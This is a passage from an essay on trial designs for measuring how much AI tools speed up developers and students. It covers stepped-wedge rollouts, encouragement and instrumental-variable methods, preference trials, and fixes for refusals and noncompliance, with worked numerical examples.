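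*Comparative Efficacy of Seven Psychotherapeutic Interventions for Patients with Depression* takes the stricter view that any waitlist is wrong when good treatments exist. Cunningham and colleagues add that waiting may do harm if it stalls people who were ready to change.

*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* makes an exception when an organisation is introducing something for its benefits and can only do so in phases. The trial then adds no overall delay and only changes who goes first. Brown and Lilford's example is Sure Start, a British programme for deprived areas. The government thought it unacceptable to leave some areas out as controls, but it introduced the local programmes in six waves between 1999 and 2003, so it could have drawn lots for the order. Because it did not, the evaluators had to compare 260 areas in the programme with 50 that were due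 to join, and the areas had not been randomised.

This exception seems right, although drawing lots has a drawback if some groups need the treatment much more than others. Organisers can treat the neediest groups first, leave them out of the comparison, and randomise the rest. If the rollout doesn't have to be phased, a stepped-wedge trial has no ethical advantage over a short waitlist trial. For developers, who lose little by waiting for a new tool, the stepped wedge's main advantage is that they are more likely to agree to take part.

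### Which kinds of AI access can be delayed

Delaying access works only if the researcher or a partner controls access. An AI company can hold back an unreleased model or a new agent feature, and an employer can hand out licences in stages. Once a model is on sale to everyone, people on a waitlist can buy it.

Participants will also keep using the AI tools they already have. This makes recruitment much easier, since nobody has to give up AI, but the trial then measures the new tool's uplift over current tools, not over working without AI.

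Phased rollouts inside companies look like the best opportunity. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called them underused and fairly cheap, because companies often can't give a new tool to everyone at once anyway. The order must be random, so the company has to involve researchers before the first wave. If managers give the tool to the keenest teams first, the rollout becomes non-random staggered adoption, which requires stronger assumptions.

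AI companies could learn something similar from their own staff. Suppose a company makes all its research teams wait 14 days before using each new model to develop more capable AI. Comparing research progress during the wait with progress afterwards may seem to show how much the new model speeds up the work.

If every team gets the model on day 14, the trial can't separate the model's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time. In the Hussey and Hughes equation, X, which marks whether a team has the model, would be 0 for every team before day 14 and 1 for every team after it. Suppose each team runs 10 experiments a week during the wait and 13 afterwards. The model may have added three, or it may have added none while something else that changed that week added three. Both explanations fit the data equally well, and recording more teams wouldn't help, because they would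 all get the model on the same day.

The wait could create a false effect. Researchers who know that a better model is coming may save their most suitable experiments for it, so output dips before day 14 and jumps afterwards. Repeating the comparison for several models would average out the effects of unrelated events, such as a holiday or a hardware failure, but would not remove a dip and jump that happened every time.

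Random start dates would provide the missing control group. The company could keep the 14-day minimum and randomly assign teams to start on day 14, 21, 28 or 35. Until day 35, some teams would still be working without the new model, so the company could use them to measure what else had changed. The drawback is that the last teams would wait three weeks longer than the policy requires.

### A workable trial

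Suppose a company with 24 software teams wants to know whether a new agent is worth buying. All teams keep their current AI tools throughout, as the control condition. Nobody has the agent for the first four weeks. Six randomly chosen teams then get it, and six more get it every four weeks until all 24 have it. Teams that share code or review each other's work should start together, to limit spillover.

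The trial needs this many teams because chance could easily produce a misleading result with only four. Four teams can start in only 24 orders, so even if the agent did nothing, the order that made it look best would come up 4.2% of the time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims. To meet that threshold with one team starting at a time, a test based only on the random order would need at least six teams, which have 720 possible orders. Twenty-four teams in four waves of six have more than two trillion possible assignments.

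Before the draw, each team lists the tasks it expects to do in each period and forecasts how long they will take. The company promises that everyone will have the agent by the fifth period but tells each team its start date only a week ahead, which gives people less reason to postpone work. The company asks the supplier to keep the same version of the agent throughout. If the supplier refuses, the supplier should at least announce its updates, so that the analysis can treat the versions separately.

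Researchers record hours per task, the number of finished tasks and how many listed tasks each team postpones. Graders score a sample of the work for quality without knowing which teams had the agent. The researchers analyze teams by their assigned start dates, even if a team begins late or ignores the agent, and estimate a separate effect for each period since adoption. They decide in advance to report the average effect over the first three periods after adoption, because in period 4 the first wave has had the agent for three periods and the last wave is still waiting, so the two can be compared.

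With one extra period at the end, the trial takes 24 weeks. Cutting each period to two weeks would halve that and make it easier to keep the agent's version fixed. But each team would then have the agent for at most six weeks while others were still waiting, which may be too short to measure its effect on people who have learned to use it well.

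## Encouraging use and correcting for noncompliance

A researcher who can't delay people's access to AI can still influence who uses it. In an encouragement design, she nudges randomly chosen people towards or away from a treatment, perhaps with a reminder, a lesson or a payment, but everyone remains free to choose. A developer who turned down METR's trials could join such a study without promising to give up AI.

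Angrist and Imbens (1991), in *Sources of Identifying Information in Evaluation Models*, saw an ethical advantage in studies that let every eligible person choose. Some doctors and some officials who ran job training programmes did not want to turn eligible people away at random. But a study that relies on nudges can measure the effect of AI only on people who respond to them, and few heavy users do.

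### Flu reminders and vitamin A

By the late 1970s, American health officials recommended flu vaccine for people at high risk, so withholding it from them in a trial would have been hard to justify. *Effects of computer reminders for influenza vaccination on morbidity during influenza epidemics* (McDonald, Hui and Tierney, 1992) describes a trial that avoided this problem by having a clinic's computer remind randomly chosen doctors when a patient was due for the vaccine. Across 4,555 high-risk patients, the reminded doctors vaccinated about twice as often as the others.

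*Assessing the effect of an influenza vaccine in an encouragement design* (Hirano, Imbens and colleagues, 2000) reanalysed data on 2,893 patients from 1980, when flu was especially severe.

| Patients | Share vaccinated | Share later in hospital with lung problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor got no reminder | 19% | 9.2% |
| Doctor got a reminder | 31% | 7.8% |
| Not vaccinated | 0% | 8.5% |
| Vaccinated | 100% | 8.4% |

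The last two rows show no benefit from the vaccine, but differences between the groups could mask a real one, because doctors had given the vaccine to patients who were already more likely to end up in hospital. The vaccinated patients were two years older on average, and 34% of them had chronic lung disease, compared with 26% of the unvaccinated. The first two rows don't have this problem, because the reminders were assigned to doctors at random.

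Selection can also exaggerate a benefit. Sommer and Zeger (1991) studied a trial in Sumatra that randomly assigned villages to vitamin A supplements for young children. Of the 12,094 children assigned to vitamin A, 2,419 never received it. Among those who did, 1.2 per thousand died, against 7.7 per thousand among all the children who went without, including those in the control villages, so vitamin A seemed to prevent 84% of deaths. However, among the children who were assigned the supplement but missed it, 14.1 per thousand died, more than double the 6.4 in the control villages. Neither group had received vitamin A, so the children who missed it must have already been in greater danger.

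Sommer and Zeger estimated the death rate among control children who would have taken the dose if offered it. Random assignment implies that about a fifth of the 11,588 control children would have missed the dose, and that these children died at the same 14.1 per thousand as those who missed it in the treatment villages. That group accounts for about 33 of the 74 deaths in the control villages. The other 41 deaths were among the roughly 9,270 children who would have taken the dose, a rate of 4.5 per thousand. Comparing this with the rate of 1.2 per thousand among children who took the dose gives a reduction of 72%, not 84%.

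### Compliers and the rest

In a study that nudges people towards AI, compliers use AI only if nudged. Always-takers use it whether or not they are nudged, and never-takers don't use it in either case. Defiers use it only if they aren't nudged.

Researchers usually can't tell which type a person is, because they see what she does with encouragement or without it, but not both. An employee who gets an encouraging email and uses AI might be a complier or an always-taker. If there are no defiers, researchers can still work out how common each type is. Suppose 40% of employees use AI without encouragement and 60% use it with encouragement. Then 40% are always-takers, 40% are never-takers, and the remaining 20% are compliers.

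| Type | Share | Output without the nudge | Output with the nudge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always-takers | 40% | 110 | 110 |
| Compliers | 20% | 90 | 105 |
| Never-takers | 40% | 95 | 95 |
| Everyone | 100% | 100 | 103 |

The nudge raises average output by 3%, but all of the increase comes from the compliers. If they are a fifth of the people, their average gain must be five times as large, or 15% of average output.

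Angrist, Imbens and Rubin set out the conditions for this calculation in 1996. Besides assuming that one person's nudge doesn't affect anyone else's results, which rules out spillover, they required four things:

- Random assignment: chance alone decides who gets the nudge.
- Exclusion: the nudge affects output only by changing whether people use AI.
- Relevance: the nudge does change how many people use AI.
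- Monotonicity: the nudge pushes nobody the wrong way, so there are no defiers.

To derive the estimator, let Z be 1 for people who get the nudge and 0 for the others, U be 1 for people who use AI, Y be output, and c be the share of compliers. Random assignment gives both groups the same mix of types. Always-takers and never-takers don't change what they do, so by exclusion their output doesn't change either, and monotonicity removes the defiers. That leaves the compliers:

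E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = c × (average effect of AI on compliers)

They are also the only people whose use changes:

E[U | Z = 1] − E[U | Z = 0] = c

Dividing the first equation by the second gives the complier average effect:

Complier average effect = ( E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] ) / ( E[U | Z = 1] − E[U | Z = 0] )

Relevance ensures that the calculation doesn't divide by zero. In the example, the result is 3% divided by 0.20, or 15%. Imbens and Angrist (1994) called this quantity the local average treatment effect. The nudge is an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes the use of a treatment and affects the outcome only through that use.

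The same division can correct an ordinary trial for noncompliance. Suppose developers in METR's first trial never used AI when it was forbidden and skipped it on 16.4% of the tasks that allowed it, as the screen recordings suggest. The coin flip then determined whether they used AI on 83.6% of tasks. Dividing METR's effect of 0.174 on the logarithm of time by 0.836 gives 0.208, so the tasks on which developers used AI took about 23% longer, compared with 19% for tasks on which they were merely allowed to.

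### When a nudge does more than nudge

Exclusion is the assumption most likely to fail. For the flu data, dividing 1.4 by 11.7 gives a drop of about 12 percentage points in compliers' risk of going to hospital. Hirano and colleagues used a fuller model that also accounts for age and lung disease, and estimated a drop of 8.2 points, from 12.1% to 3.9%.

They then allowed for reminders also affecting always-takers, the patients whose doctors would have vaccinated them anyway. The reminders now seemed to lower always-takers' risk by 5.3 points and compliers' by only 3.7, though both figures are very uncertain. Reminders can't have helped always-takers by getting them vaccinated, but they may have led doctors to vaccinate these patients earlier or give them other treatment or advice. McDonald, Hui and Tierney had thought the better results were most likely due to greater use of the vaccine, but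 Hirano and colleagues concluded that the data contain extremely weak evidence that the vaccine worked.

Advice about AI can also affect results without changing whether people use it. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, emailed a random half of the students on an econometrics course in Chile before their final exam. The emails explained how to use the course's AI assistant as a tutor, by working step by step, generating practice questions and checking answers. They raised use of the assistant by 11 percentage points and exam results by 0.22 standard deviations. Dividing the gain in results by the increase in use would suggest that using the assistant raised results by two standard deviations, enough to lift an average student above about 98% of the class. That is implausibly large, so the emails must have helped students who would have used the assistant anyway, by changing how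 they studied. Gallegos sensibly estimated the effect of receiving the guidance instead.

An employer's nudge could also break the assumption if it affects work in ways other than increasing AI use. A message praising AI may make staff think management is watching their output, and a training session takes an hour away from work. Researchers can reduce the problem by giving the control group an equally long message or lesson about something unrelated to AI.

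Defiers are probably rarer, but some people who use AI quietly might stop when an email reminds them that the company logs AI use. If there are defiers, dividing the nudge's effect on output by its effect on AI use gives a weighted difference between the effects of AI on compliers and on defiers, which de Chaisemartin (2017) warns could be very misleading. Suppose a nudge leads 25% of people to start using AI and 5% to stop. If AI raises the starters' output by 10% and the stoppers' by 30%, average output rises by 2.5% − 1.5% = 1%. Dividing by the 20-point net increase in use gives 5%, which is less than AI adds for either group.

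### When almost everyone already uses AI

Suppose the same encouragement now raises use from 92% to 97%. Only 5% of people are compliers, a quarter of the earlier share, so dividing by that share makes any random error in the output comparison four times as large. Since random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the researcher needs 16 times as many people to get the same precision.

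These samples are large because output varies a lot between people. If the standard deviation of output is half the average, estimating the complier effect with a standard error of 5% of average output takes about 10,000 people when AI use rises from 40% to 60%. When use rises from 92% to 97%, it takes about 160,000 people, which is more than most employers have.

A larger sample doesn't remove the bias that arises when the nudge violates the exclusion assumption. Suppose the encouraging email contains a tip that raises the output of people who already use AI by 0.5% of the average. If 40% of people are always-takers, the tip adds 0.2% to average output, and dividing by a complier share of 0.20 inflates the complier effect by one percentage point. If 92% are always-takers, the tip adds 0.46%, and dividing by a complier share of 0.05 inflates the effect by more than nine points. High use therefore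 increases the bias in two ways, because the tip helps more people and the complier share is smaller.

Earlier in the same course, Gallegos's encouragement had only a weak effect on use. Before the midterm exam, he sent a third of 303 students three messages about the AI assistant. Under university rules, he couldn't stop the others from using it, and about half of them did. The messages raised use by 11 percentage points, with a confidence interval from roughly zero to 23. Exam results rose by only 0.05 standard deviations.

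Gallegos estimated that learning about the assistant because of the messages raised results by 0.25 standard deviations, but the interval runs from a loss of 0.8 to a gain of 1.3. The result is therefore consistent with an assistant that does serious harm and with one that works better than most human tutoring. The effect of using the assistant is even harder to estimate, because the calculation divides by the increase in use, which could be so close to zero that the estimate could take almost any value. By the final exam, 95% of students who didn't get the guidance emails were using some AI tool to study, so encouraging students to use AI in general could have added very few new users.

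### Three experiments with software developers

The largest study to use this method on working programmers took place when many had never tried AI. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed experiments at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies ran the experiments to decide whether to adopt GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly suggested the next lines of code as a developer typed. Cui and colleagues measured output in pull requests per week.

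| Company | Developers | When access differed | Effect of adopting Copilot on pull requests | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 1,746 | September 2022 to April 2023 | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | 320 | July to December 2023 | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Manufacturer | 3,054 | September to October 2023 | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| Combined | 4,867 after exclusions | | +26% | +6% to +46% |

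Microsoft emailed half of the developers in its experiment an invitation to sign up for Copilot. Only 8.5% of them signed up in the first two weeks. Microsoft sent two reminders in February 2023, and take-up rose to 42.5% within two weeks. But by then developers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and were asking for access. Microsoft ended the experiment early, in April, and gave them access to Copilot. The two groups' use of Copilot had differed substantially for only a couple of months.

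Accenture added a training session and asked managers to encourage their teams, and more than 60% of the invited developers adopted Copilot. The manufacturer invited everyone in random order over several weeks, as in a stepped-wedge trial. It had by far the most developers, but they differed in access so briefly that its estimate gets only about 6% of the weight in the combined result, compared with 64% for Microsoft's.

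After the control group gains access, the original invitation predicts Copilot use less and less well. By January 2024, 75.6% of Microsoft's invited developers had adopted it, against 64.0% of the former controls. Cui and colleagues kept the later data but gave more weight to periods when the difference in adoption was large. This is better than picking an arbitrary cutoff, but it doesn't account for differences in experience. A developer counts as an adopter from the first time she uses Copilot, so someone with a year's practice counts the same as someone who started last week. If practice matters, early access raises output even among people who would have adopted Copilot later anyway, which violates the exclusion assumption.

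Cui and colleagues also compared adopters with non-adopters over time, without relying on random assignment. The estimated effect was 8% at Microsoft, below the experimental estimate, and 53% at Accenture, above it. They took this as a sign that different kinds of developers respond to encouragement in different firms. Perhaps junior developers, who gain more, are more likely to read every email, or perhaps the people who respond write little code and gain less. The experimental estimates are so imprecise that chance could also explain both gaps.

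The combined result is decent evidence that Copilot increased pull requests in 2022 and 2023 among developers who adopted it when invited, but not that the increase was a quarter. A second Accenture experiment failed when layoffs affected 42% of its participants. Including it requires guessing who had adopted Copilot, and lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

### A study that students joined without knowing it was about AI

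In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly allowed some students to use AI and forbade it to the others, then tested everyone without AI. More than 80% of students at the college already used AI, but the recruitment materials called the project a study on learning and didn't mention AI, so attachment to AI could hardly have affected who signed up. Leaving AI out of the recruitment materials probably works better for a half-hour session in a computer room than for a study that covers weeks of someone's job.

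Of the students allowed to use AI, 68% did, while almost nobody in the control group did. (Contractor and Reyes's March 2026 version gave 69%.) Students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points, or 0.27 standard deviations, higher on the test than the control group. Dividing by the share who used it gives an effect of 10 percentage points, or 0.40 standard deviations, for compliers, the students who used AI only because they were allowed to.

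These compliers are a less unusual group than those in most encouragement designs. If the control group can't get AI at all, the study has no always-takers or defiers, and everyone who uses AI when allowed is a complier. Angrist and Imbens proved that the division then gives the average effect on everyone who takes up the treatment. However, this design requires some people to work without AI.

The result depends on measuring use correctly. The 68% comes from the logs of ChatGPT accounts that the researchers provided. By the students' own reports, allowing AI raised its use by only 60 points. Dividing by 0.60 instead of 0.68 would have raised the estimated complier effect from 10 points to more than 11. When people hide their AI use, researchers underestimate how many are compliers and so overestimate how much each one gained.

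The study also had a smaller flaw that may have broken the exclusion assumption. Computers in the AI group had ChatGPT open in a browser tab, while those in the control group had Google open instead. If the missing Google tab made students in the AI group search less even when they ignored ChatGPT, then permission to use AI affected them without their using it. The effect on the results was probably tiny, but opening the same tabs for both groups, and adding ChatGPT for the AI group, would have avoided it.

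### Paying people to stop

When nearly everyone uses AI, researchers have more room to nudge people away from it. They could offer randomly chosen employees money for each week without AI and leave them free to ignore the offer. Everyone stays in the study, including those who turn the money down, so the researchers don't lose their control group to refusals. Suppose they try two amounts:

| Offer for a week without AI | Share using AI | Average output |
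| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 95% | 100 |
| $50 | 75% | 98 |
| $200 | 45% | 92 |

The compliers here are people who would normally use AI but stop for the money. At $50, 20% of employees stop and average output falls by 2, so AI was adding an average of 10 to their output. Raising the offer to $200 persuades another 30% to stop and lowers average output by another 6, so AI was adding an average of 20 to the output of this second group. The study doesn't measure the effect on the 45% who keep using AI even for $200.

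Offering every participant the same payment to work without AI would understate the average effect on users if the people who accept a small payment are those who gain least from AI. Offering different amounts would let researchers test this, along with METR's view that refusals made its estimate too low. If people who demand more money lose more output without AI, that supports METR's view. If they don't, they may be demanding more because they find working without AI unpleasant.

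Cheating biases this design more than it biases a nudge towards AI, because participants have a reason to lie. If 20% of people claim to have stopped but half of them secretly continue, dividing by 20% instead of 10% halves the estimated effect. Researchers would need to block or log AI use, as Zhao and colleagues did when they paid people to go without AI assistants. The payment must also not change people's work in other ways, so it shouldn't depend on how much they produce. A week is probably too short to show how people would work once they had readjusted to working without AI.

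### When control patients switch to the new drug

Cancer trials often let control patients switch to the new drug once their disease gets worse, because few doctors would deny a dying patient a drug that might help. The intention-to-treat comparison then understates how much longer patients live with the drug than without it. Removing the switchers, or ignoring what happens to them after they switch, introduces selection bias because patients switch when they are doing badly.

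James Robins and Anastasios Tsiatis proposed a way to correct for this in 1991. Their method assumes that the drug stretches a patient's remaining life by some factor k, so dividing the time spent on the drug by k converts it into time without the drug:

Survival without the drug = time off the drug + (time on the drug) / k

Because patients are randomly assigned, average survival without the drug should be the same in both groups, so the researcher tries different values of k until the two averages match. Suppose that patients who take the drug from the start live 24 months, and that control patients switch to it after 6 months and live another 12. With k = 1.5, estimated survival without the drug is 16 months in the treatment group and 14 in the control group, so 1.5 is wrong. With k = 2, it is 12 months in both. The drug therefore adds 12 months of life, whereas the intention-to-treat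 comparison of 24 months with 18 gives only 6.

This works only if the drug has the same relative effect whenever a patient starts it. Suppose instead that the drug doubles remaining life if taken from the start but multiplies it by only 1.5 if started after the disease has worsened. Control patients then live 6 + 9 = 15 months. The two groups now match at k = 2.5, which implies 9.6 months of life without the drug and a benefit of 14.4 months, when the true benefit is still 12. The correction overestimates the benefit because it treats the late starters' smaller benefit as a sign that patients would have died sooner without the drug.

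Another approach stops counting patients when they switch and gives extra weight to similar patients who don't. This avoids assuming a constant effect but requires records of everything that influences both switching and survival.

The same correction could apply to a developer who works on a task by hand for four hours, gets stuck, and finishes it with AI in one more. If an hour with AI does the work of two, the task would have taken her six hours by hand. However, AI may speed her up much more than usual when she is stuck, or much less if the easy parts are already done. The method also relies on her reporting when she opened the chatbot. It seems most useful when people switch at a recorded time for reasons unrelated to the task, as when a company gives its whole control group access on the same day.

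### Do compliers matter?

The economists Angus Deaton and James Heckman have objected that complier effects describe the wrong people. Researchers can't identify which participants are compliers, and a different nudge would produce different ones. A free lesson might persuade people who find AI confusing, while a cash bonus might persuade people who find it dull, and the two groups may gain different amounts. On this view, researchers should choose their question first instead of letting the nudge determine which question the study answers.

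Imbens replied in 2010 in "Better LATE Than Nothing", where LATE stands for local average treatment effect. He conceded that compliers are often not the group people most want to know about. But researchers can estimate the effect on compliers without strong assumptions, and he thought it better to report that effect and then argue openly about how far it extends to others than to hide the extrapolation inside a more ambitious model.

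Imbens's reply is convincing when a decision concerns the people who respond to the nudge. A company deciding whether to remind its remaining non-users to use AI should want to know the effect on people who respond to reminders. His reply is much weaker when nearly all the people of interest are always-takers, as they are for a company that wants to know what its AI licences are worth, or for METR, which wants to know how much AI speeds up developers who refuse to work without it.

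In the earlier example with three types, researchers can work out every number in the table from the data. Everyone who uses AI without the nudge is an always-taker, so researchers can observe always-takers' average output with AI, which is 110. They can then use the average for all users in the nudged group to calculate that compliers produce 105 with AI. But they cannot tell from the data what always-takers would produce without AI, because none of them works without it. If use rises from 92% to 97% and AI adds 15% for compliers, AI could add nothing or 40% for always-takers. The average effect among all users would be about 1% in the first case and 39% in the second, but the study's data would be the same.

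*Instrumental Variables* (Imbens, 2014) discusses a model in which people choose between hunting and fishing according to which gives them the bigger catch. If people choose whether to use AI in the same way, always-takers, who use it without encouragement, gain more from it than compliers, who use it only when encouraged. The effect for compliers would then be a lower bound on the effect for always-takers. This assumes that people know roughly where they gain. METR's first trial suggests that developers could rank their own tasks by how much AI would help, but it doesn't show that developers who gain more from AI use it more. Some always-takers may use AI out of habit or because their employer expects it.

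Encouraging more people to use AI can't show how it affects always-takers, because they would use it anyway. Paying people to stop can turn some always-takers into compliers, starting with those who mind least. The developers who wouldn't work without AI for $50 an hour would be among the last to accept, and how many accepted would depend mostly on the budget.

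## Accounting for the people and tasks that drop out

A researcher can pay people to let a coin flip decide whether they work with AI, rather than pay them to stop using it, which leaves the decision with them. She also randomises how much she offers. Each level of pay then has its own small trial, with some people working with AI and some without it. Comparing results across the levels shows whether people who need a higher payment to take part gain more from AI.

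### Randomising the pay for joining

Suppose a researcher invites 900 developers to a trial like METR's. She pays everyone the same hourly rate but offers a third of them $100 for joining, a third $500 and a third $2,000.

| Fee | Share who join | Time AI saves those who join | Time AI saves the people added by the larger fee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | 40% | 10% | |
| $500 | 60% | 15% | 25% |
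| $2,000 | 75% | 18% | 30% |

The last column follows from the others. The 60% who join for $500 consist of the 40% who would have joined for $100 and another 20% who would not. With a for the share who join and e for the measured saving:

Saving among the added people = ( a₂·e₂ − a₁·e₁ ) / ( a₂ − a₁ )

For the step from $100 to $500, this is (0.60 × 15 − 0.40 × 10) / 0.20 = 25%. In this example, reluctant developers gain more, which a trial that offered only $100 would have missed.

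The calculation assumes that nobody who would join for a small fee would turn down a large one, and that the fee doesn't change how people work. Varying a fee for joining is better than varying the hourly rate, because the hourly rate also affects which tasks people submit. The results will also be noisy. Even if each measured saving had a standard error of 4 percentage points (METR's was about 6 for its 47 new developers), the 25% would have a standard error of about 14 points, too large to distinguish it from the 10%.

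A quarter of the developers turned down even $2,000. If AI saves them 30% of their time, like the last group to join, the average saving across all developers is 21%. If it saves them nothing, the average is 13.5%, and if it saves them 60%, the average is 28.5%. The trial provides no direct evidence about which of these figures is right, or about whether the upward trend continues.

A Norwegian survey shows how such an assumption can fail. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) describes how Statistics Norway invited a random sample of 10,000 adults to answer questions about work during the first Covid lockdown. It randomly varied their chance of winning a prepaid card worth $110, from zero to 10%. Among those invited online, 45.7% took part with no chance of a prize and about 52% with the best odds. Statistics Norway also had employment and earnings records for everyone,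 so it could check who was missing. The people whom the prize attracted were even less like the non-participants than those who took part without it, so higher participation made the survey less representative.

Dutz and colleagues found signs of two kinds of non-participants: those who saw the invitation but decided the prize was too small, and those who never saw it. The two groups differed from participants in opposite directions, so a trend among people who respond to money was a poor guide to people who never saw the invitation. In an AI trial, the researcher should record who opened the invitation and extend the trend at most to those who read it and declined. Even that extension is a guess, because someone who refuses $2,000 may have a deadline that week rather than an unusually high uplift.

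### Letting people choose

Researchers can also give people with strong preferences the treatment they want and keep collecting their data. The psychologists Chris Brewin and Clare Bradley proposed this design in 1989, and it became known as the partially randomised preference trial. Researchers describe both treatments and ask each person whether she strongly prefers one. They give those who do their choice and assign everyone else at random. An AI trial of this kind would have four groups: people who chose AI, people who chose to work without it, people randomly assigned to use AI, and people randomly assigned to work without it.

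Hardly anyone refuses to join a preference trial. *Psychological issues in clinical trial design* (Bradley, 1997) reports that only 3 of 373 women declined to join the first one, which compared two methods of abortion. A later study randomly assigned 273 women with heavy periods to be invited to either a preference trial or an ordinary one. Nearly all of those invited to the preference trial joined, compared with 70% for the ordinary trial. However, only 67% of the women in the preference trial agreed to have their treatment chosen at random, so the design added information about women who would otherwise have stayed away but did not enlarge the randomised group.

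Comparing the two randomised groups gives the effect of AI on people who have no strong preference about using it. Bradley also suggests comparing people who chose a treatment with people who were randomly assigned to it, to see how much motivation matters. In AI studies, a gap between these groups could just as well come from differences in skill or in the kind of work they do.

People who insist on a treatment are not always the ones who benefit most. Bradley describes a study in Sheffield that let about 400 people with diabetes choose between insulin pumps and injections. Those most attracted to the pump after an introductory lecture tended to want a device that would manage their diabetes for them, but the pump took more effort than injections. In the first two years, pump users had far more cases of ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication.

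Under this design, nearly all the developers who refused METR's trial would choose AI, so METR would still not learn how long their tasks take without it, which is the main gap in its data. But METR would at least have their task lists, their forecasts and the hours they spend on tasks with AI.

A two-stage version can measure the effect on people who prefer AI. The statistician Gerta Rücker proposed it in 1989, and *Incorporating Participants' Welfare into Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (2022) describes it briefly. A first draw decides who may choose their treatment, and a second draw assigns everyone else. Suppose an AI trial produces these results:

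| Group | Average hours per task |
| --- | --- |
| Free to choose (80% choose AI) | 3.2 |
| Assigned to AI | 3.3 |
| Assigned to no AI | 5.2 |

Freedom to choose works like a nudge, so the complier calculation applies. The group free to choose takes 2 hours less per task than the group assigned to no AI. Dividing that gap by the 80% who choose AI gives a saving of 2.5 hours per task for them. The group assigned to AI takes 0.1 hours longer than the group free to choose. That gap comes from the 20% who would rather not use AI, and dividing by 20% shows that AI adds half an hour per task for them. Both figures assume that choosing a tool doesn't itself make people work better.

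Everyone still has to accept the second draw before knowing the result of the first. If half the participants may choose, the chance of having to work without AI falls from one in two to one in four. Some reluctant developers might accept that, but those who won't take any risk will still decline.

Researchers can also ask all participants about their preferences, randomise them regardless, and estimate the effect separately for those who are keen on AI and those who are indifferent. This is easy to add to any uplift study. However, *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems* (2023) points out that stated preferences may differ from true ones. A developer may exaggerate her attachment to AI if she thinks it will keep her out of the no-AI group.

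### Odds that follow preferences

In a selective trial, a participant's chance of treatment rises with her willingness to pay for it, according to the World Bank blog Development Impact. The economists Sylvain Chassang, Gerard Padró i Miquel and Erik Snowberg proposed the design in 2012. In an AI trial, participants could pay by giving up part of their wage. For example, researchers might offer each developer a choice between an 80% chance of AI at $50 an hour and a 20% chance at $100. A developer who takes the first offer gives up $50 an hour to raise her chance of having AI by 60 percentage points, so having AI must be worth at least about $83 an hour to her.

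Whichever offer people take, some of them get AI and some don't, purely by chance. Suppose 100 developers take each one.

| Offer taken | Hours with AI | Hours without AI | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% chance of AI | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 20% chance of AI | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The average saving is 2.25 hours, but a researcher who pools all the developers will find no saving. The developers with AI average 3.6 hours overall, because 80 of them average 4 hours and 20 average 2. Those without AI also average 3.6 hours, because 20 average 8 hours and 80 average 2.5. She has to compare developers with and without AI within each row, then average the two savings.

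Chassang and his co-authors were mainly concerned with effort. A treatment may seem to do nothing because it is useless, or because people who expected little from it didn't bother to use it properly. Checking whether it works for people who were willing to pay for it helps to distinguish these two explanations.

Narita (2021), in *Incorporating ethics and welfare into randomized experiments*, replaces real payments with an imaginary market. The researcher asks how much each person would pay for each treatment and predicts from earlier data how much it would help them. A computer gives everyone the same artificial budget and uses it to buy each person the assignment odds they would like best. A chance of getting a treatment costs less for people it is predicted to help more, and the computer adjusts prices until demand matches the number of places. It then gives everyone at least a small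 chance of each treatment, so that comparisons between people with the same odds remain fair.

Narita proves that no other design with the same number of places and the same minimum odds could make some people better off, on these measures, without making others worse off. In a large trial, people also gain almost nothing by lying about what they would pay. He simulated the design with data on 1,540 Kenyan households from a trial that protected springs from contamination. Every household had at least a 20% chance of each condition. The average household's willingness to pay for what it got was 89% higher than with ordinary random assignment. The estimates were nearly as precise, with a median p-value of 0.04 instead of 0.03. The simulation used households that had already joined a trial, so it can't show whether better odds would persuade refusers to join.

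The design is less useful among heavy AI users. If they all value AI equally and expect the same benefit, Narita's market gives them all the same odds and becomes an ordinary trial. However, AI access is rarely scarce, so a researcher could give everyone an 80% chance of AI, though the estimate would be less precise. Its variance is proportional to 1 / (p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of AI. To match the precision of a trial with even odds, the researcher would need 56% more people at 80%, and more than five times as many at 95%. An 80% chance seems worth the larger sample if it brings in developers who would otherwise refuse, but a 95% chance probably isn't.

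### METR's proposed changes

METR has listed several changes to its own design, and each one would reduce some losses while risking others.

| Change | Losses it should reduce | Problems it may worsen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher pay | Refusals, withheld tasks | Hidden AI use |
| Shorter, more intensive trials | Refusals, hidden AI use | Missing long tasks |
| Tasks set by the researcher | Withheld tasks | Unrepresentative work |
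| Randomising developers | Withheld tasks | Refusals, dropouts, imprecision |

Higher pay is the most direct remedy, and METR would learn more from it by randomising the amount. But generous pay also attracts people who mainly want the money, and they may be tempted to secretly use AI to earn it with less effort.

People give up less in a short trial, and researchers can watch them more closely. But a one-day session is too short for a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without it, which is the kind of task that developers withheld. It also measures how people cope on the day they lose AI, before they have readjusted to working without it.

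If the researcher sets the tasks, participants cannot withhold any. She can give everyone a fixed amount of time and score how far they get, as METR did in its pilot with two AI models, so that even a half-finished task counts. But people can still refuse to join, and the result depends on her choice of tasks, which may suit AI better or worse than the developers' own work.

Randomising developers rather than tasks makes refusal worse, and it also means the trial loses more data when someone drops out after assignment. If a developer assigned to work without AI quits, the trial loses all the work she would have done, rather than the single task it loses when a developer who has AI for half her tasks abandons one.

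For developers who refuse to work without AI, the best design is probably a one- or two-day trial with set tasks, scored progress and randomised payments for joining. Its results would be narrower than those of METR's original design, which measured AI's effect on the work developers were doing anyway.

### Putting bounds on unfinished tasks

With any study design, some participants will leave tasks unfinished, more often when they have to work without AI. The researcher can then calculate the range of possible effects, given that some results are missing.

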